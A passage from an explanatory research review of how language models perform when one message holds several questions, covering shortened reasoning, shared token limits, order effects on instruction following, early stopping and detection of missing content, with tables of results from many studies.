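Li and colleagues also gave the models random groups of six questions from the complete test sets, including ones the models often got wrong. The table gives averages across models. Its token counts include both the reasoning and the visible answer.

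| Test | Tokens per question, alone | Cut in groups of six | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 5,802 | 61% | −10.5 |
| MATH-500 (mixed competition problems) | 3,329 | 42% | −5.7 |
| Integrals (calculus exercises) | 2,416 | 61% | −2.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions in 19 subjects) | 1,188 | 68% | −7.5 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 952 | 57% | −2.3 |
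| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 503 | 68% | +2.4 |
| OneWordQA (simple facts) | 349 | 63% | +1.9 |

Token use fell by about two thirds on the two tests with the shortest reasoning, and accuracy went up. OneWordQA asks for facts such as capitals and chemical symbols, while StrategyQA requires a few steps of common-sense reasoning. Long deliberation seems to have led some models to abandon correct answers to these questions. The OneWordQA average excludes one model because it often broke the required answer format when given several questions. Its score dropped from 82% to 29%, but those format errors are little evidence of what it knew.

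The averages also hide large differences between models. On GPQA-Diamond, the small DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 49% to 24%, while Claude Opus 5 lost 0.9 points. Claude's loss is much smaller than the 7 points in the main test, no doubt partly because these groups were smaller. The complete test also includes questions that Claude sometimes gets wrong alone but may get right in a group, which can offset some of the losses.

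Results on AIME, the hardest test, are one of the few direct signs that models leave out answers. The researchers couldn't extract all the answers from 10.7% of the grouped replies, and in most of those cases the model had given fewer answers than there were problems. Some of these replies may have been cut short, since 4.8% reached the length limit.

Li and colleagues call a task fragile if a model solves it alone but fails it more often when the prompt includes other tasks. For a given model, the same tasks tend to be fragile across different prompts. The researchers compared how much accuracy each task lost in prompts that differed in size, in the other tasks they included and in task order. After correcting for random noise, they found a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that the losses followed exactly the same pattern.

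The correlation between different models at the same prompt size was only 0.24, compared with 0.56 for two Qwen3 models trained in the same way. The low correlation across models suggests that fragile tasks aren't simply the ones that are difficult for every model. The part of a compound question most at risk therefore depends on which model answers it.

### A second question compared with irrelevant text

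Other kinds of added text also shorten a model's reasoning, but even a very short question can shorten it much more. Deng and colleagues kept one maths problem the same and changed what came after it. Adding a statement cut the reasoning on the problem by 15% in the small DeepSeek-R1 model and 8.5% in Qwen3 4B Thinking. Adding an empty slot for a second question cut it by 17% and 15%. Adding "1+1=?" cut it by 43% and 49%, about as much as adding a hard problem did.

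Adding 1 and 1 takes almost no effort, so a need to save effort for it doesn't explain the shorter reasoning. The presence of another answerable question seems to have been enough to cause it. If this carries over to ordinary messages, a trivial final question, such as what time zone a meeting is in, could shorten the reasoning on the difficult question before it.

Enough irrelevant text can have an effect of similar size. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on 400 olympiad-level problems in several settings. One setting put two problems in each prompt, and another put a single problem after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays.

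| Model | Reasoning cut by a second problem | Accuracy lost, in points | Reasoning cut by Shakespeare | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30% | 12.1 | 43% | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 19.9 | 32% | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 9.8 | 51% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 41% | 15.8 | 14% | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | 9.8 | 21% | 4.0 |

The cuts in reasoning from a second problem are fairly close to the 31% that the power law predicts. But the accuracy losses aren't proportional to the cuts. The plays shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning more than a second problem did, but lowered its accuracy only about half as much. They shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning nearly twice as much as a second problem did, and lowered its accuracy by the same amount. A second problem must therefore lower accuracy in some way besides shortening the reasoning, perhaps because the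 model confuses the two problems or mixes up its answers.

Earlier conversation can shorten a model's reasoning, as the plays did. The largest cut in the study, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered each GPQA-Diamond question after an unrelated one in the same chat. Its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so it must not need many of the reasoning tokens it normally uses on such questions.

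When Shakespeare's plays are added to the prompt, the model mostly cuts back on checking. In Qwen3-32B, the plays reduced the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. To test this more directly, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. With only the problem in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the same traces, it did so 46% of the time and wrote "wait" and "maybe" less than half as often.

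A loss of checking would fit the pattern of which tasks are fragile. A second look may catch mistakes on hard questions, but it matters less on easy ones because the first answer is usually right.

### Whether short reasoning is what causes the errors

Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how much reasoning the model gave each task in a group, then giving it the same task alone and cutting off its reasoning at that length. Accuracy fell even further than it had in the group, and it again fell most on the tasks with long reasoning. So too little reasoning can produce the pattern by itself. The comparison can't show that it is the only cause, because a model that is cut off may not have reached an answer yet, while one that shortens its own reasoning usually has.

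Two experiments by Rodionov and colleagues suggest that length is only part of the problem. In the first, they took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written after reading Shakespeare plays and added "Wait, let's check everything again." Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when the researchers removed them. The earlier reasoning was identical in both cases, so the irrelevant text must have made the extra checking less useful.

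In the second experiment, researchers trained a small model to keep reasoning at nearly its full length despite irrelevant text. After a long unrelated conversation, it wrote 2,606 tokens per problem, compared with 2,869 for a problem alone, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. Neither experiment used a second question as the distraction, so both are only indirect evidence about compound questions.

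Why the reasoning shrinks in the first place is unknown. Li and colleagues say so plainly, and Rodionov and colleagues offer no account of what happens inside the models. Srivastava and colleagues suggest three possible causes, none of which they tested:

- The model may be under some pressure to fit all its answers into one response, perhaps because training has given it a sense of how long a response should be.
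- A short first answer may set the style for the ones that follow.
- The presence of several questions may act as a sign that none of them calls for exhaustive work.

The "1+1=?" result counts against the first two suggestions as full explanations. The extra question needs hardly any room, and it came after the problem whose reasoning shrank, so no earlier short answer could have set the style. The third suggestion fits the result better. If models react to the number of questions rather than the work involved, that would also help explain why the difficulty of the second question made so little difference. But this is an inference from an experiment with a different purpose.

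### What the stages of training change

Li and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, an open model that researchers can examine at several points in its post-training. The earliest version was trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The next was also trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The last was then trained on problems with answers that a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

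All three versions shortened their reasoning at similar rates as the number of tasks grew, but the final version lost substantially less accuracy for the same reduction. Practice on checkable problems apparently taught the model to get more from short reasoning, or to waste less of it, but not to divide its effort any better.

The first two versions had much the same fragile tasks, and the final version shared somewhat fewer of them. The correlations used for this comparison have wide margins of error, up to 0.35 either way, so this difference may not be real.

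Rodionov and colleagues ran the same three versions on pairs of maths problems and saw smaller differences. The accuracy loss fell from 4.3 points in the SFT version to 3.8 in the DPO version and 3.1 in the final one, and the cut in reasoning shrank from 32% to 22%. Both studies find the problem already present after the first stage, but neither shows whether training on compound prompts from the start would prevent it.

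### When the questions share a fixed limit

In the experiments so far, the models could have written more. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gave a model a fixed number of reasoning tokens to share across 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, each with a stated point value. The prompt gave the limit and the goal of scoring as many points as possible. The model could work through the questions in any order. Once it had used up its reasoning tokens, the researchers asked for its answers in a separate message.

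The top three rows of the table are correlations averaged over seven models, where 0 means no relationship. The bottom two cover the five open models that the team ran itself. A question counts as worked on if the model used at least 200 tokens on it or returned to it.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and later position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Reasoning and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
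| Reasoning and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Questions worked on | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Questions with no reasoning at all | 16% | 33% | 51% |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until they ran out of tokens. Later questions got less reasoning, especially in longer exams. Harder questions got somewhat more, but this effect faded as exams got longer, which suggests that models use extra tokens when they get stuck on a hard question rather than setting them aside beforehand. A question's point value had almost no effect on how much reasoning it got.

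Part of the fall in coverage was unavoidable. In a version of the exam with programming questions, the researchers set the limit at about three times what a typical question took alone, to match the pressure in the maths exams. No model could have worked fully through twenty questions within that limit. The average number of questions the open models worked on still rose, from 4.0 in the shortest exams to 8.1 in the longest.

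The models Fan and colleagues tested were poor at choosing which questions to work on. The researchers estimated which questions offered each model the most points for the fewest tokens, then compared them with the questions the model worked on in ten-question exams. When point values were random, the overlap was 59%, the same as chance. The questions the models worked on had a 76% overlap with the earliest questions in the exam. About a third of all reasoning went to questions that the same model got wrong even when given each one alone with a much larger token limit.

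Telling the open models to plan their effort wisely raised the share of questions they worked on in the longest exams from 40% to 54%. The extra effort didn't go to the more valuable questions, though, so the lack of such an instruction was not the only problem.

In another comparison, the researchers divided the limit equally among the questions and gave each one to the models separately. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 points out of 100 higher in the shared exam than on the separate prompts. With twenty, all seven scored lower in the shared exam, by 5.0 points on average. Separate prompts also prevent the questions from interfering with each other, so dividing effort doesn't fully explain the difference.

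Li and colleagues found that without a limit, models reason less about each question than they would if it were asked alone, but still reason about nearly all of them. When there is a limit, they reason a good deal about the first questions and not at all about half of a long exam. They evidently don't cut back early enough to reach the end, even though the prompt gives the total.

A model that hasn't reasoned about a question can still guess when someone asks for its answers. An ordinary chat has no such follow-up, and a model that runs out of tokens partway through may never mention the remaining parts. But few people state a token limit in a message, and three or four everyday questions rarely come near a chat service's built-in limits. The exam is more relevant to long lists of hard questions than to the baker's three.

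### From exam problems to open-ended answers

All these experiments use questions with a single correct answer, so shorter reasoning does no harm as long as the answer stays right. They don't test requests for advice, where a response can be correct but have too little detail to be useful.

The counts of reasoning tokens also leave out the text the user reads. A model could think less about each part and still write a full paragraph on it, or think at length and reply in one line. There is less evidence about the visible text, and the findings are mixed.

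Srivastava and colleagues come closest to measuring answer length per part. Not counting the reasoning trace, the two models they tested wrote an average of 851 tokens per question when given one question at a time and 127 when given fifteen together. GPQA inflates the first figure, because o1 wrote over 8,000 visible tokens per question on that test. Without GPQA, o1's average falls from 392 tokens for one question to 192 for five and 155 for fifteen. Its answers were still only about half as long with five questions, and someone might well put that many in one message.

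Their average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, so most of the missing text can't have been needed to get the answers right. Li and colleagues found losses instead, and scoring may explain some of the difference. Srivastava and colleagues counted an answer as wrong when a model got stuck reasoning about a single question and ran out of tokens, and combining questions made this less likely. They also used only 100 questions from each set, which is too few to draw firm conclusions about any one set.

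Models seem to shorten their output less when they answer without a reasoning trace. Rodionov and colleagues found that after the Shakespeare text, Qwen3.5-27B cut its reasoning by 53% with the trace on and its visible solutions by 19% with the trace off. A version of OLMo 3 built to answer directly wrote more per problem when it got two maths problems (1,139 tokens) than when it got one (925). So the power law for reasoning tokens can't simply be applied to the length of a written answer.

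The shorter answers that Hou and colleagues found in compound replies probably also have a different explanation, because nearly all of the models they tested write no separate trace and so had no hidden reasoning to cut. A tendency to keep replies to a familiar length could produce the same result, but nobody seems to have tested that. There also seems to be no published comparison of the length of each part's answer in open-ended compound replies with its length when the question is asked alone.

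The experiments give little reason to expect that shortened reasoning would lead to wrong answers to the baker's message. All three questions are closer to the simple factual and common-sense questions that the models answered as well or better in groups. The risk would be higher if the baker also asked the model to rescale the recipe for a different tin and adjust the water for a wetter dough. This part takes several steps of arithmetic, and the model could easily miss a mistake in one of them if it didn't check its work. The reply could then give all four answers confidently and at similar length, even though the one that needed more work was wrong.

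## Whether the order of the parts decides which one suffers

There is no firm evidence that order matters much in messages with three or four questions, so it is unclear whether moving the baker's arithmetic question, which may be the part most at risk, to the front would help. Studies of longer prompts disagree, partly because some look at where a part appears in the prompt and others at where something is required in the answer.

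### The same question in first, middle and last place

Hou and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took factual messages with three independent questions and reordered the questions so that each one came first, in the middle and last. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and InternLM2.5 7B, answered every ordering, and a judge model compared each answer with a reference answer. The paper's first version and its revision report different results. The table shows win rates averaged over the three questions.

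| | First place | Middle | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, first version | 45.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1, revision | 41.2% | 40.1% | 40.4% |
| InternLM, first version | 53.3% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| InternLM, revision | 50.3% | 45.2% | 50.4% |

The first version concludes that performance declines from the first position to the last. Its figures are better evidence of an advantage for the first position than of a steady decline. Llama's win rate on the questions that originally came first fell from 45.5% in the first position to 34.5% in the last, but on the questions that originally came second it barely changed (43.0% and 42.5%).

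The revision concludes that models do best on the first and last questions and worst on the middle one. This is true of InternLM, which scored about five points lower on the middle question, but Llama's averages for the three positions are only about a point apart.

Each version of the paper cites earlier research that agrees with its result. The first cites the SIFo benchmark, where models did worse on later steps, but those steps depended on earlier ones, unlike the paper's questions. The revision cites studies of long documents, but the paper's messages are short.

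Neither pattern is firm. The subset has 100 factual messages, so each average covers at most 300 answers, with a margin of error of nearly six points. Comparing the same questions in different positions removes some of that noise, but neither version reports how much remains. The revision also used a different judge model, GPT-4o mini, and a different scoring method. If new grading or new replies can shrink Llama's six-point drop to one point, the drop was not a reliable finding.

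Both versions show a small advantage for the first position over the middle. It appears in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would give, because all of them used the same two models and the same questions.

### Position in a list of instructions

In IFScale, the keyword test with up to 500 required words, Jaroslawicz and colleagues found a bias towards earlier instructions. They divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity*, this ratio is close to 1 with few instructions and peaks at 150 to 200 instructions, where models miss late words noticeably more often than early ones. At the highest counts, the errors are spread evenly over the list again.

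Some of that evening out occurs because a model that omits nearly all the words must omit most of each third of the list. Llama 4 Scout included only 6.7% of 500 words, or about 33. Even if all 33 had come from the first third, the model would have missed 80% of that third and 100% of the last, a ratio of just 1.25. The stronger models included well over half of the words, so this limit can't explain an even spread in their errors.

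A ratio can also make a small difference look large. If a model misses 1% of early words and 2% of late ones, the ratio is 2, but few readers would notice the difference. The peak may also have moved since 2025, because the newer models Arize tested could include all 500 words and so had almost no errors at 150 to 200 words.

Elder and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position in a list of up to ten and whether models followed it. They shuffled the instructions in 538 prompts and calculated how often five open models followed the one in each position. They were checking whether models do worse on longer lists because those lists have more "middle" instructions, but the models generally followed the middle ones as often as the first and last. With 538 prompts, the rate for each position has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the test could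 have missed a small effect.

This agrees with IFScale, where position also made little difference in short lists. But "no consistent relationship across models" could also mean that different models favour different positions. *Instruction Capacity* describes an older experiment by a different team from the one that measured thinking budgets. Models had to write texts containing 3 to 20 required words. Position mattered for every model, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 favoured early words, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones.

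Chen and colleagues, who built SIFo, saw similar variation in a preliminary experiment. They put six writing constraints in all 720 possible orders for each of 20 tasks. The best order depended on the model and the kind of constraint. Eliav moved the whole rule list between the user's message and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever set up the chatbot. This also helped some models and hurt others.

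*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, the study of long lists with a single total at the end, tested whether the order of the items mattered. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took one of their five sets of prompts, shuffled the items in each prompt twice and ran it again. Success rates hardly changed at any list length.

The shuffling test shows that the particular order of the items made little difference, but it doesn't show that models handle late items as well as early ones. Some items come last in any order, so a model that miscounted the last tenth of every list would get the total wrong about as often however the items were shuffled.

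### Position in the answer

A requirement can come early in the prompt and still be due at the end of the answer. For example, the baker might write, "End with one line on whether to bake it, but first explain why it didn't rise." Models tend to answer ordinary compound questions in the order they were asked, so the part asked last is usually also answered last. If that answer is weak, the cause could be its position in the prompt or its position in the answer.

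In keyword tests, a word's position in the list can differ a lot from its position in the model's answer. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested 36 models on writing a sentence that contained four given words. The best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, kept the words in the given order about a fifth of the time by default and about three quarters of the time when told to. So a word late in IFScale's list would not necessarily come late in the report.

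*Instruction Capacity* uses a word-replacement task to separate the effect of a rule's position in the list from that of a word's position in the answer. For GPT-4o mini, the rule's position had a stable effect of its own. Accuracy also stayed level early in the answer and then began to drop. Well into the drop, each doubling of the word's position divided the odds of a correct replacement by about 14. At that rate, accuracy starting at 99.9% would fall to 98.6% after one doubling, 83% after two and 25% after three.

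Accuracy began to drop at around the 80th word for short texts and the 600th for the longest, though it started lower on long texts. The baker's reply might well be longer than 80 words, but those figures don't apply to it because it doesn't involve checking every word against a table of rules.

Much longer answers show a similar decline, though hardly any compound question needs an answer of this length. *Instruction Capacity* also reviews LongGenBench, which tests whether a model puts required content at set places in a very long text. At 16,000 tokens, the open model Qwen2-72B met 24% of those requirements and wrote 94% of the prescribed parts. At 32,000 tokens, it wrote only 66% of the parts.

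### Requirements due at the end

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) looked for a similar kind of forgetting in language models, using over 8,000 prompts. In the main test, each prompt started with a writing task that had a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters, and most then added a second task. A program checked whether the reply followed the rule.

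| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One school maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Mittal reports a loss of 2–21%, while the drops in this table range from about 1 to 19.5 points. More work didn't always lead to more failures, as DeepSeek and Llama followed the rule more often with three maths problems than with one. However, the figures for several problems come from fewer prompts and have wide margins of error.

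Adding a formatting rule also lowered the models' accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions by 6 to 10 points. Mittal highlights a fall in o4-mini's maths accuracy from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. With five problems and a rule, the same model scored 54%, so neither the rule nor the number of problems explains the fall well.

According to Mittal, the rules most at risk are those that apply at the end of the answer. Adding one maths problem lowered DeepSeek's success rate at ending with a set phrase by 50 percentage points, and the other two models' rates by 17. It hardly changed how well the models followed rules against using commas or certain words. But each kind of rule had only six prompts, so a 17-point drop is a single prompt.

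Two of Mittal's other examples involve rules that apply to the entire reply, so they aren't really about endings. Llama lost 50 points on writing the reply in JSON, a data format, and DeepSeek lost 44 on using an exact number of bullet points.

Mittal also read 187 replies that got the added task right but broke the formatting rule. In 44 of them, the model had written the required ending and then kept writing. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the rap with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below it. The checker counted this as a failure, but the model had applied the rule only to the rap, which is a reasonable reading of the prompt.

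These failures reveal little about whether models skip the last question in a message, because the added task came last in the prompt and Mittal chose replies in which the model had done it correctly. The study is better evidence that a second task makes models less reliable at following a rule attached to the first.

### Hard parts first

Order could also matter because of what comes early, not just how early it comes. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested this with writing tasks that had seven or nine constraints. They ranked kinds of constraint by how often models failed them, then scored each order by comparing every pair of constraints:

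order score = (pairs with the harder one first − pairs with the easier one first) / all pairs

The score is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run the other way. The team tested 12 orders of each seven-constraint set, or 24,000 prompts. Most of the six models did better when harder constraints came first. Llama 3 8B followed 53.3% of constraints in the easy-to-hard order and 61.0% in the hard-to-easy order. The gap was about 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger Llama 3 70B did clearly better with harder constraints first only when there were nine constraints.

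Two kinds of constraint account for much of Llama 3 8B's gain. The model wrote in the required language 67% of the time, up from 28%, and avoided commas 53% of the time, up from 23%. Its success rate on every other kind changed by less than ten points, and fell slightly on two of the easier kinds. A language rule has to be followed from the first word, so putting it early may help for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

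The gap was larger when the constraints were given one at a time over a conversation. Llama 3 8B followed 44% of them in the easy-to-hard order and 71% in the hard-to-easy order. But much of this gap seems to come from an advantage for the constraints given last. Constraints on content, such as adding a postscript, were the easiest kind, and the final reply met them 87% of the time when they came late but only 17% when they came early. A later rewrite can easily drop a postscript. We can learn little from this result about questions asked in turn, because the answer to an earlier question stays in the chat.

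Zeng and colleagues then tried to explain the order effect by estimating how strongly each constraint influenced Llama 3 8B's replies. For every token in a reply, they estimated how much less likely it would have been without a given word of the prompt:

influence = P(token | full prompt) − P(token | prompt without the word)

They approximated this difference mathematically instead of deleting each word and running the model again. Across 200 prompts for each of three orders, the constraints had the most total influence in the hard-to-easy order. The model more often followed the kinds of constraint that had more influence. In random orders, influence was similar at every position, including the middle.

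Order caused the change in success in this experiment, because the team changed nothing else. The evidence that attention explains this effect is correlational. A reply that follows a constraint contains words that depend on it, so the constraint's high influence could be a result of the model following it rather than the cause. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change how much attention a constraint gets inside the model while keeping the prompt the same.

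### Possible causes

Models may miss a question halfway down a long pasted email because they make poorer use of text in the middle of a long input. *Instruction Capacity* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who asked models questions about a set of documents and found that accuracy was highest when the relevant document came at the very start or end. This popular explanation doesn't work well for three questions in a row, because they sit close together. Models also showed no general weakness in the middle with Elder's ten instructions or Zeng's seven.

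The parts may also compete for attention. Mittal suggests that while a model works on a demanding task, that task dominates its internal state and the formatting rule loses influence. Unlike a ban on commas, which matters at every token, a required ending becomes relevant only after hundreds of tokens about something else. Similarly, *Instruction Capacity* proposes that GPT-4o mini gets worse because each new word takes it further from the rule list at the start of the prompt. Neither study tested its explanation. Competition alone would make all the parts worse, so another factor, such as distance, is needed to explain why one part suffers more.

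The simplest reason later parts suffer is that models solve problems in the order given. In the exams with a shared token limit, described earlier, they used most of their reasoning on the first questions and often never reached the last ones. This can happen even when a model reads the whole prompt well. If this is the cause, later parts should suffer mainly when the model runs short of tokens.

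### When order could matter

These causes suggest four conditions that could reconcile the results. The first is the number of parts, since IFScale's gap between early and late instructions appeared only in long lists. The second is the length of the answer, because the model may reach a late part thousands of tokens after reading the question. The third is a token limit, which makes this worse by cutting off whatever the model has left until last. The fourth is which model is tested, because if one does better on early parts and another on late ones, an average over both can show no effect even though each has a bias.

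The baker's message meets none of the first three conditions, and nobody has measured whether current models favor the earlier or later parts of messages like it. Someone who pastes in a supplier questionnaire with 80 questions has more reason to worry that the model will miss some on the last page, but the evidence for that comes from keywords, exam problems and formatting rules. No study cited here has changed the order of ordinary questions in a message and counted how often the model left each one out.

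## Why a missing part goes unnoticed

A model leaves one part of a question unanswered only if it ends its reply too soon, fails to detect the gap, and hasn't had this tendency removed by training. Experiments have shown that a learned habit of stopping early can make models leave details out of image captions, and that models often overlook missing content when acting as graders. No one seems to have traced a skipped question in an ordinary chat to either cause.

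### How a reply ends

A model predicts the end token like any other, so whether a reply stops early can depend on chance. Suppose a model gives the end token a probability of 60% after the sentence on dry yeast. A system that always picks the most likely token would stop there every time. A system that picks at random according to the probabilities would stop there in about six replies out of ten, so the baker could get a complete answer by asking again.

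A model can't add anything after the end token. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, expresses this as a rule that gives all the probability after that token to an empty padding token.

Post-training affects how a model ends its text. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) notes that the original Llama 3.2 has one end-of-text token, while the post-trained version also stops at tokens that end a message or a turn. The post-trained version's chance of stopping is therefore the combined probability of all these tokens.

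Stopping matters most when a model has to cover a set of things. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a list as the chance of each item, given the items before it, multiplied by the chance of stopping after the last one:

P(list) = P(stop | *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ) × Πᵢ P(*e*ᵢ | *e*₁, …, *e*ᵢ₋₁)

A model can therefore stop while items are still missing, even if it would recognise each of them. The team showed models fifteen words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", then asked either about one word at a time or for all the words that fit. They scored both tasks with F1, which combines the share of fitting words that the model found with the share of its picks that were correct. The version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 0.60 when judging single words and 0.26 when listing all that fit. The version with 72 billion parameters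 scored 0.77 on single words but only 0.48 on lists.

Early stopping explains only part of that gap, because the lists also contained wrong items. The gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01 when GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, so a model that writes no reasoning trace may be more likely to leave out something it could have supplied.

### Anticipating the length of the reply

A model might stop too soon because its internal state at the start of the reply already favours a short one. Good evidence suggests that this state contains information about length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that calculates a number from a model's internal state, on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probe used the state at the end of the prompt to predict the length of the reply, and it did better than a constant guess in every test.

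For Llama 3.1 8B on school word problems, the prediction of reply length was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for guessing the median every time. Replies to the same problem varied by about 35 tokens, so no prediction from the prompt could do much better than that. Some of the information is fairly obvious, since a formula that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of the improvement over guessing the median.

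Other studies also found that length is partly settled early. *LARFT* (2026) predicted the final length from a model's state at the first word of the reply, and *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) also predicted length from internal states. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that instead drafts all positions of a text at once and then refines them. When the model was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, a reply of more than 55 tokens was already very unlikely after the first step, before the words were settled, and the finished text had 50 tokens.

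Merzouk and colleagues also pushed the internal state along the direction that the probe associates with length, which changed the average reply of Llama 3.1 8B from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. This shows that the state can control length, at least in that model and on those problems, but not that the model relies on the same information when nobody interferes. The team didn't compare the effect with that of a push in a random direction, or check whether the shorter replies were still correct.

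The anticipated length can also change as the model writes. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", the probe's estimate of the remaining text rose by 73 tokens on average, while at comparable points it hardly changed. That average comes from 55 occurrences, and the probe may have reacted to the word itself.

A low anticipated length may make models skip questions, but this is only a conjecture because all of these prompts contained a single task. To help test it, researchers could add a question to a message and see whether the anticipated length grows enough to fit the answer. They could also push the model towards shorter replies and record whether it drops whole parts or trims all of them.

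### A learned habit of stopping early

The best causal evidence comes from small models that describe images. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) started with three models trained on short captions. They then trained these models further solely to make the end token less likely, without giving them examples of what to write instead.

The captions grew from about 10 words to between 21 and 44, and they mentioned more of what was in the pictures.

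| Model | Listed objects mentioned, before | Listed objects mentioned, after | Score for invented objects, before | Score for invented objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 48.6% | 60.8% | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| BLIP-2 T5 | 43.8% | 60.8% | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| PaliGemma | 54.9% | 57.9% | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The models could evidently supply these details already, but they had learned to stop too early to include them. The longer captions also contained more mistakes, although the score exaggerates the increase because it counts any object missing from the short reference captions as invented. Forbidding the end token while the model wrote worked much worse and produced repetitive, often incoherent text.

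The experiment shows that a learned length habit causes omissions in image captions, but the claim has only indirect support for compound questions. The models were small and old, and a caption has no list of questions to answer. FLAN-T5, which returned about one verdict when asked for five, may have learned such a habit from tasks with one answer each, but nobody has tested this by changing the probability of its end token.

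A model that learns when to stop can stop too late as well as too early. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) describes a medical model whose reports were too short on one set of X-rays and too long on another. Training it on where to put the end token reduced both problems.

A tendency to avoid long replies probably explains few omissions in everyday chats. The baker needs a reply of perhaps 100 words, and most models in *LIFEBench* (2025) refused or dodged requests for long texts less than 5% of the time, even when asked for 4,096 words.

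### Finding what is missing from a copy

A model about to stop too early could still recover if something in its computation or reasoning trace revealed that a part was missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of detecting missing content. Models received an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list exactly the missing ones. The documents were poems, number sequences and sets of code changes. A short conventional program could solve the task perfectly.

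The table gives F1 scores as percentages for five of the fourteen models.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

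Added text was much easier to find than removed text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter books instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Reasoning raised scores on removed lines by only about 8%, and it used around 8,000 extra tokens per document, more than the two texts combined.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, which matches the information needed at a given step against a "key" for each token in the text. A line removed from the copy leaves no keys there to match, unlike an inserted line.

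To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 67 to 83, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40 to 62. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. The researchers didn't examine attention inside the models. Even with the markers, Claude scored only 65 on code changes, so the gaps weren't the only problem there.

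The wording of the request also affects the scores. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) repeated the code test and got 45% with the original, specific prompt but 23% with a more general one. The general prompt led the model to name about 26 lines per document, although fewer than four were missing. A low F1 score can therefore come from naming too many lines as well as from overlooking the missing ones.

These scores are also out of date. In June 2026, models from early 2025 still topped the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's web page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. Newer models may do much better, but the evidence about them comes from other tasks.

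### Checking an answer against a question

AbsenceBench only loosely resembles the check that the baker's reply would need. An answer isn't a copy of the question, so a model can't compare the two line by line. It has to judge whether the question has been answered, whatever wording the reply uses. On the other hand, the message has only three parts, each stated plainly.

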